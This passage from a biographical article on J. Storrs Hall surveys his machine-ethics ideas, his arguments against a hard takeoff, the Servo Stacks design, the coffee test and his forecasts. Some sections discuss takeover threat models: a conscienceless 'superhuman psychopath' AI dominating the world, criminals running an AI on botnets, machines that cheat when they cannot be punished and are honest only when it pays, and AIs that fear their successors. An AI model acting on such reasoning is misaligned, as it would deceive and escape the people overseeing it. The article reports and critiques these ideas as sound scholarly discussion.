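Hall called the wider pattern the "moral ladder". A strategy slightly nicer than its neighbours can often prosper, and its success makes room for an even nicer one. But the nicest strategies would not survive among the cheats at the bottom. He thought an AI that understood this would look for other cooperators and join them.

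These traits would help a machine achieve its goals, whatever they were, so a machine that wanted to harm people would also value knowledge and long plans. Hall had located the difficulty in the utility function, and most of his invariants leave that function unchanged. The tit-for-tat calculation also depends on later rounds in which the victim can retaliate, and a machine strong enough to take everything at once would face no such rounds. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports that the AI researcher Joshua Fox made this point in a talk, arguing that such benevolence depends on others' power to monitor, punish and reward, which people may not have over a superintelligence.

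In 2000, Hall valued a conscience because it made its owner obey the moral code even against self-interest. By 2007 he expected AIs to have less need of one, because they would understand the long-term consequences that moral codes exist to handle. Such foresight protects humans less well, because unlike a conscience it would not restrain a machine that could cheat safely.

### Self-improvement and the hard takeoff

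How much power one machine could gain depends on how fast it could improve itself. In *Self-improving AI*, which grew out of a talk at the AI@50 conference, Hall (2007) first asked whether a machine could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers thought not, and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". One reason for doubt was that programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko had made promising discoveries and then stalled. Another was that, to learn quickly, a system has to assume in advance what kinds of pattern it will meet, and the stronger its assumptions, the fewer things it can learn.

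Hall replied that engineers had never built a factory that could reproduce itself either, yet living cells do it. He had defended assemblers in much the same way. His main example was science. One scientist may be stuck with the wrong assumptions, but a scientific community holds many different ones, and some will fit the problem. Science has no known limit on what it can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could be part of a machine version of that community, so Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible.

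The same reasoning led Hall to expect self-improvement to be slow. He thought the average person might fall just below the level needed, since only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. Improvement would therefore become self-sustaining only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

By his own figures, this might not take long. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same price, and could read a book in a second. This assumes that speed doubles every year. If it grew 1.5-fold a year, the rate in his 2000 essay, the gain after ten years would be only 58-fold, and a 1,000-fold gain would take seventeen years. But even a 58-fold gain would let one machine do the work of a large research group, and anyone with more hardware could run more copies.

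In *Beyond AI*, Hall used these arguments against a hard takeoff, in which an AI without a conscience, a "superhuman psychopath", suddenly improves itself so far that it dominates the world. He thought someone would almost certainly build such an AI, probably within two decades, but doubted that it could take over. He estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run even one human-level mind, and their owners had other uses for them. He expected the first programs to be slow and full of bugs, and to need years to learn. He also thought that one more AI researcher would hardly speed up the field, and that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers", not programmers. He had the order wrong, since programming was among the first skilled jobs AI came to do well. Hall expected about a decade to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and ones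 significantly more capable than people, with no single group in control.

He allowed for two exceptions. The first was that criminals might run an AI on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Hall put the power of the whole internet at either 10,000 human brains or ten, depending on the estimate of a brain's computing power, and thought a botnet could gather only a fraction of 1% of it. With the figure of 10,000, that could still be dozens of minds, but he preferred the figure of ten because slow connections would waste much of the power. The other exception was if Minsky was right that a mind needs far less computing power than a brain seems to use. An ordinary office computer system would then be enough for anyone who found the right learning method. Hall thought Minsky was closer to the truth than most researchers believed, but that a self-improving AI would still need a great deal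 of costly trial and error.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, adds a reason for delay that Hall did not consider. An AI able to improve itself would, like people, have reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself. Hall had assumed that machines would want smarter successors. Even if Salib is right, a machine that fears its successors need not care about humans.

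### Does intelligence make machines good?

In *Beyond AI*, Hall acknowledged that companies would build selfish AIs, that armies would build ones with equally disturbing motives, and that large differences in ability could remove the pressure to cooperate. He was still optimistic. He argued that people had become more moral over forty thousand years, mostly because better ideas had made them smarter, while their genes stayed much the same. In support, he argued that career criminals tend to have low IQs and that rich countries owe most of their wealth to education and trustworthy institutions. He thought AIs could start out kind, unlike human infants, who start out selfish, and could inherit the experience of earlier AIs directly. Designers could also leave out anger and the human habit of obeying authority against conscience.

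The main objection to this optimism is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cited Bostrom and applied the point to Hall by name, calling his evidence about criminals an example of anthropomorphic bias. Low IQ and crime may go together because of how human minds and societies work, and a machine need not resemble either. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would get better at it as it grew more capable, but would be honest only when honesty helped it make them.

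This disposes of the evidence about IQ, but not of Hall's whole case. He wanted people to build moral traits in from the start, and he never held that every intelligent machine would be good. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, are closer to him than their title suggests. They examined three ways in which intelligence might lead to moral behaviour and found them insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. Hall was proposing deliberate design, so the remaining dispute is about whether the design would last.

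Hall hoped that AIs would read all of moral philosophy and understand it better than people do, but understanding may not be enough. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung argues that a superintelligence with goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however well it could judge right and wrong. He also gives tentative reasons to expect this of systems built with methods like today's machine learning.

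### *Beyond AI* and its claim to be first

*Beyond AI* (2007) appeared that May with praise on its publisher's page from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called it a "must read", and the programmer Eric Raymond. On the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) found the first two thirds a well-written but otherwise ordinary survey of AI, but thought the last five chapters should shame most professional philosophers. He objected that Hall had noticed the danger of unequal AIs and then called the idea of a single one taking over "ludicrous". If some AIs improved faster than others for long enough, Peter wrote, most of the book's ethics would become irrelevant. He did not think it obvious whether the Neanderthals would have survived by learning to trade with modern humans. Hall wrote in his paper on self-improvement that humans out-competed the Neanderthals for game and habitat.

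Peter was also unmoved by the point about criminals, because one intelligent wrongdoer, such as Mao, can do more harm than a great many stupid ones.

When a blogger called Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* the first machine ethics book, Hall replied in the Foresight Institute's *First machine ethics book* that *Beyond AI* was "the first book dealing exclusively with these issues" and had come out a couple of years earlier. An author's note in Cosmos' *J. Storrs Hall* similarly describes *Beyond AI* as the first full-length non-fiction treatment of the subject.

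*Beyond AI* came out before *Moral Machines*, but it is not exclusively about machine ethics. Its table of contents runs from cybernetics through search and learning to the design of a brain, with ethics only in the closing chapters. The philosopher Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality*, about simulated robots that play games like the prisoner's dilemma, had also come out earlier, in 1992. There was work on the subject before the 2000 essay too. The essay's bibliography lists "Towards the Ethical Robot" by James Gips and "The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems" by Umar Khan, both in a 1995 collection.

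## The Foresight presidency, research on general AI and later writing, 2008–2026

In February 2009 the Foresight Institute made Hall its president. His predecessor, Christine Peterson, stayed on as vice president. She said in the institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) that with his expertise the institute could "broaden to include a wider variety of coming technologies".

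In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, a fundraising message apparently from late 2008, Hall had already told the members that AI and nanotechnology shared what he called autogeny, roughly the capacity of a system to build or extend itself. He wrote that a car's satellite navigator would have astonished an AI researcher of the 1960s but did not help anyone build the next AI device, as a machine that could learn skills for itself would. Similarly, denser memory chips did not help anyone build a machine to repair cells.

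He blamed politics for both detours. Research money, he said, attracted people who were not getting any, and they redirected it from the original goal to applications. For AI he cited a "Kefauver Amendment", which he said had barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding basic research. He must have meant the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to have a direct military purpose but did not outlaw basic research as such.

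As president, Hall lived in Laporte, Pennsylvania, and had an office 2,800 miles away in Menlo Park, California. On the Foresight Institute's blog, he used this commute, 40 hours by car, to explain why a person might want a flying car. He also blogged about machine ethics and the "Feynman Path", the physicist Richard Feynman's idea of using remote-controlled hands to build smaller hands, which would then build still smaller ones. Another post discussed Drexler's argument that self-copying machines would not evolve as living things do. Living designs tolerate small changes, whereas a gear with one extra tooth jams unless its neighbour changes too.

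In January 2010 Hall spoke at a Foresight conference on roadmaps to nanotechnology and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He had served on working groups for both roadmaps. His CV lists his presidency as ending that year but gives no reason.

### Servo Stacks

Hall presented a design for a general intelligence called Variac at the first AGI conference in 2008, and another called Servo Stacks at the second in 2009. In *The robotics path to AGI using Servo Stacks* (2009), he started from the brain's origin as a controller for the body. Evolution usually copies an existing structure and changes it a little, so he expected abstract thought to run on copies of the machinery that moves limbs.

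The basic unit is a servo, a controller that compares a goal with a measurement and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does. Hall's version, the "sigma", keeps a memory of records, each holding a goal, the starting state, the action taken and the change that followed. The sigma finds the record that best matches the present state and goal, then repeats the action recorded there.

Suppose a sigma controls an elbow (the example is not Hall's). It has recorded that motor command 3, given at 20 degrees, moved the joint by 10 degrees. If the elbow is now at 22 degrees and the goal is 32, the sigma gives command 3 again. Because the record holds the change and not the end position, the sigma can also try command 3 as a first guess for moving from 60 degrees to 70. If another record links command 6 to a movement of 20 degrees, the sigma can estimate that a movement of 15 degrees needs a command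 of about 4.5.

The sigma can use the same records for other tasks if the signals are routed differently. If the predicted next state is fed back into the sigma in place of the measured one, the sigma simulates the movement while the arm stays still. If the sigma receives only a series of observed states, it can find the goal that fits them and so recognise what somebody else is doing.

Each sigma sets goals for the ones below it. The lowest sigmas deal with muscles and skin pressure, and those above them deal in turn with joint angles, footsteps, finding the way from room to room, serving coffee and, at the top, entertaining guests. A concept is a set of sigmas and connections that are active together, so the concept of a duck is a working network that can recognise, simulate or imitate a duck. Higher sigmas can exchange parts of such networks, so they can make "pick up the blue ball" from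 "pick up the red block", "red block" and "blue ball". If the robot hears "Dutch the blue blog", it checks possible meanings against actions it can simulate and settles on "Touch the blue block".

Statistical methods create new sigmas by searching the robot's signals for patterns, more or less at random. The new sigmas then compete in an agoric market, like those Hall had studied at Rutgers, and earn by predicting what happens next. The robot starts with a small kernel of built-in abilities, such as waving its arms and learning to follow them with its eyes, and adds more capable layers. Hall took this part of his design for a mind from his own 1999 nanotechnology paper on self-replicating factories.

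Money enters the market at the top, where it represents the robot's motives. Hall called this part "a very simplistic stub". It paid for answering questions and doing as asked. A conscience would have to go in this part, but the design, which came two years after Hall's book on the conscience of machines, did not include one.

The test robot, an upper body with cameras and arms, was meant to learn to discuss and move wooden blocks, as the program SHRDLU had done with simulated blocks around 1970. Hall described early experiments with the learning methods but gave no results for the complete robot. He was right that processing power would be the bottleneck, but the systems that made AI much more general in the 2020s learned mainly from text, without a body.

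### The debate with de Garis and the Cambridge chapters

At a workshop after the 2009 conference, Hall debated Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher working in China. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* lists the debate as "Artilect War or Utopia?", along with a panel on the hard takeoff. Both men had given talks on the same themes at the AGI-08 workshop a year earlier.

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis predicted that world politics later this century would be dominated by the question of whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity. He expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions. Hall held that advancing AI would create a utopia, according to *Debate on AGI* (2009), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

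The war De Garis describes is between groups of people, and it could break out even if the machines would have been kind. Hall's case for moral machines in *Beyond AI* therefore does not answer this warning. Neither does Hall's expectation of a slow takeoff, which would give people more time to form hostile camps.

In 2011 Cambridge University Press published two chapters by Hall in the collection *Machine Ethics*. One reprinted "Ethics for Machines". The other, "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", was new, unlike most of the book, as the forum notice *Hall ethics for self-improving machines 2011* pointed out. In 2000 Hall had mainly asked what designers should build into a machine. The new chapter takes up the problem of his 2006 lecture, machines that can change what their designers built.

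Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* cites the chapter's last two pages for the hope that machines with the right values could solve many human problems and improve the world morally. The article also notes that people have not formulated most systems of values precisely enough to program them. Hall's idea of a conscience that learns its code would partly avoid this obstacle, but somebody would still have to decide which code it should learn.

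### The coffee test

Hall's test for AGI has lasted better than his designs. In October 2009 Ben Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI, and Itamar Arel held a meeting at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap for the field. They wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a program hand-coded for one purpose could not. Hall described his proposal, the Wozniak Test, in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. He named it after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had said no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

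The robot has to knock at the front door, explain itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Hall thought that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in different homes. He admitted that engineers could hand-code most of the skills, but said it would be cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot. He argued that the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any household chore. Because this argument depends on cost, a company that wanted the publicity badly enough could spend the money on hand-coding anyway.

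The test became one of seven scenarios in the published roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall wrote with eleven co-authors. Other scenarios included learning unfamiliar video games and attending a preschool or a high-school class. The paper also added details to Hall's test. For example, the robot should notice when it has knocked on the wrong door, and should know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not. The paper listed 14 areas of competence and suggested that a system good at half of them, in several scenarios, would be very substantial progress. It set no order for the skills because researchers disagreed about which should come first.

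Tim Tyler, a reader of Hall's blog, objected that controlling a robot was a separate and slow engineering problem, and that games and puzzles were purer tests of intelligence. Hall disagreed in the Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?*, but later developments support Tyler on this point. AI became very good at puzzles, mathematics and programming while robots still had trouble in kitchens, so the abilities are more separable than Servo Stacks implied.

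The task was also hard for a language model when a person did the physical work. In an informal trial, *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a person followed instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025. The job should take about seven minutes, but the model made three mistakes that it could not recover from without human help. Much stronger models have been released since.

Robots have improved quickly too. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson set household challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025, when he thought home robots were 15 years away, and that robots met them within months. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that makes coffee in a busy kitchen, and TechSpot describes a wheeled home robot called Memo preparing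 an espresso. But Hall's test starts at the door of a stranger's home, and WFTV reported that unfamiliar homes were still the harder challenge.

### The forecasts

Hall made his clearest forecast in the 2008 message. He expected the loop to close in AI within a decade, by about 2018, and in nanotechnology in the decade after that, by about 2028. In 2018 people still designed and programmed AI systems almost entirely themselves. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. By the standard Hall had applied to the satellite navigator, the loop in AI was closing about eight years later than he had forecast.

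Hall was right that AI would come before nanotechnology. His forecast for nanotechnology has two years left, and nobody has built a factory that works with atomic precision and can copy itself. He also expected desktop fabricators to develop in the 2010s as personal computers had in the 1980s, and to lead fairly directly to nanofactories. 3D printers spread, but they have not led to nanofactories.

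His predicted dates also moved later. In 2008 he thought nanotechnology and AI would begin to have major effects outside the laboratory in "the next decade or two". Ten years later, in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he again predicted "a decade or two", this time for machines that could make almost anything with atomic precision.

In *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, a paper for a 2011 conference in Melbourne, Hall (2013) revisited the forecasts that Solomonoff (1985) had made in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff had expected a general theory of problem solving between 1986 and 2035, and both self-improving AI and the understanding of English between 1991 and 2045. Hall credited him with arguably the first mathematical model of the Singularity, based on intelligent machines whose cost falls exponentially. He reviewed the milestones after 25 years and offered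 a revised version. Solomonoff's ranges have held up well, but they each span about 50 years, which makes them hard to get wrong.

### *Where Is My Flying Car?*

Hall self-published *Where Is My Flying Car?* in 2018, and Stripe Press reissued it in 2021. It began as a memoir about the technology people had expected when he was a child. In 2008 he had blamed the politics of funding for stalling AI and nanotechnology. In the book he extended this explanation to technology in general and added other causes: culture, regulation and, above all, energy.

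He summarised this in a WhoWhatWhy podcast interview, *Why Doesn’t Our Technology Live Up to Our Science Fiction?* The historian Henry Adams had noticed around 1910 that people were using more and more energy. The trend continued until about 1970, when energy use per person in the United States levelled off at around 10 kilowatts. This covers all uses, including industry and transport, and equals a hundred 100-watt bulbs burning day and night for every person. At an illustrative growth rate of 2% a year, it would have tripled by 2026.

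Hall collected predictions by science-fiction writers and futurists of the 1950s and 1960s and estimated how much energy each would have needed. Those that needed less than about 10 kilowatts per person had generally come true, while those that needed much more, such as flying cars, had not.

The pattern is striking but does not show that a shortage of energy stopped the inventions. Machines that use a lot of energy also tend to be expensive, dangerous and hard to build. Airliners, Hall's own example, stopped getting faster as they approached the speed of sound, where further speed takes much more energy, and manufacturers worked on saving fuel instead. Energy use could also have levelled off because oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, engines improved and factories moved abroad.

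Hall thinks Americans became "dumb, fat, and happy". In his view, comfortable people needed progress less, and the counterculture of the 1960s attacked whatever was big and powerful. Established interests also resisted change, an observation he traces to Machiavelli. He points to China, where people are poorer and energy use is still rising.

His main example is nuclear power. He says the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but surveys afterwards found that about two thirds of the public thought a nuclear plant could explode like an atom bomb. He blames deliberate misinformation, interference by Congress and a regulator headed by an opponent of nuclear power. These may explain why construction did not recover, but they cannot explain why the energy curve flattened around 1970, before the accident.

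In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a review of the self-published edition, Seliger recommended the book for asking the right questions but doubted many of its answers. He thought the best explanation for the lack of flying cars was that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong. He also questioned Hall's claim that cars and highways were a major cause of the postwar boom, because the war had destroyed much of other countries' industry.

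Seliger found Hall least convincing on greenhouse gases. Hall had identified some failed climate predictions, but these do not make all later ones wrong. He was interested in the climate partly as an engineer, and in 2008 he gave a talk on a "Weather Machine" that would use nanotechnology to control the climate. According to a later author's note on the bookseller Bookswagon's website, he was an expert reviewer of climate models for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This is a weak credential, because the panel opens its reviews to people who declare their own expertise.

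Hall does not seem to have replied to Seliger. The complaint that the book needed a careful editor applies less to the reissue, because Stripe Press gave Hall an editor who, he says, made the book much more readable.

### Language models and resistance to AI

In the book, Hall argued that nanotechnology, nuclear power and AI would together shape the 21st century. He thought people would need AI to design molecular machines and nuclear energy to power them. The book treats AI as a tool for engineers, a much smaller role than it had in *Beyond AI*.

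The WhoWhatWhy interview is also the latest statement by Hall on AI found so far. It is undated, but he speaks of large language models as new and says he is "pushing 70", which suggests about 2023. He was "very bullish" on AI and robotics and credited mostly cheap computing power. He said researchers had found techniques that "just work" but were far from knowing everything needed to make an intelligence. He said he had predicted in his last AI book that money would pour in once people saw the techniques working.

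When the interviewer asked about people who feared AI, Hall talked about vested interests. He imagined teachers' unions opposing a language model that could tutor every schoolchild, much as musicians' unions had once opposed recordings. He thought such resistance would impede AI only "at the edges". He discussed threats to jobs and status, but not the danger he had written about in 2000, a powerful machine without a conscience. His complaints about regulation in the interview were about aircraft and nuclear plants, and he proposed no rules for AI.

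In December 2023 the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ep. 20* (2023) publicised another podcast with him, on flying cars, tiny robots, multi-level cities and a "second nuclear age". Hall, a licensed private pilot, now lives on Chesapeake Bay in Virginia, where he works on aircraft design through the company Eastern Shore Flying Cars.
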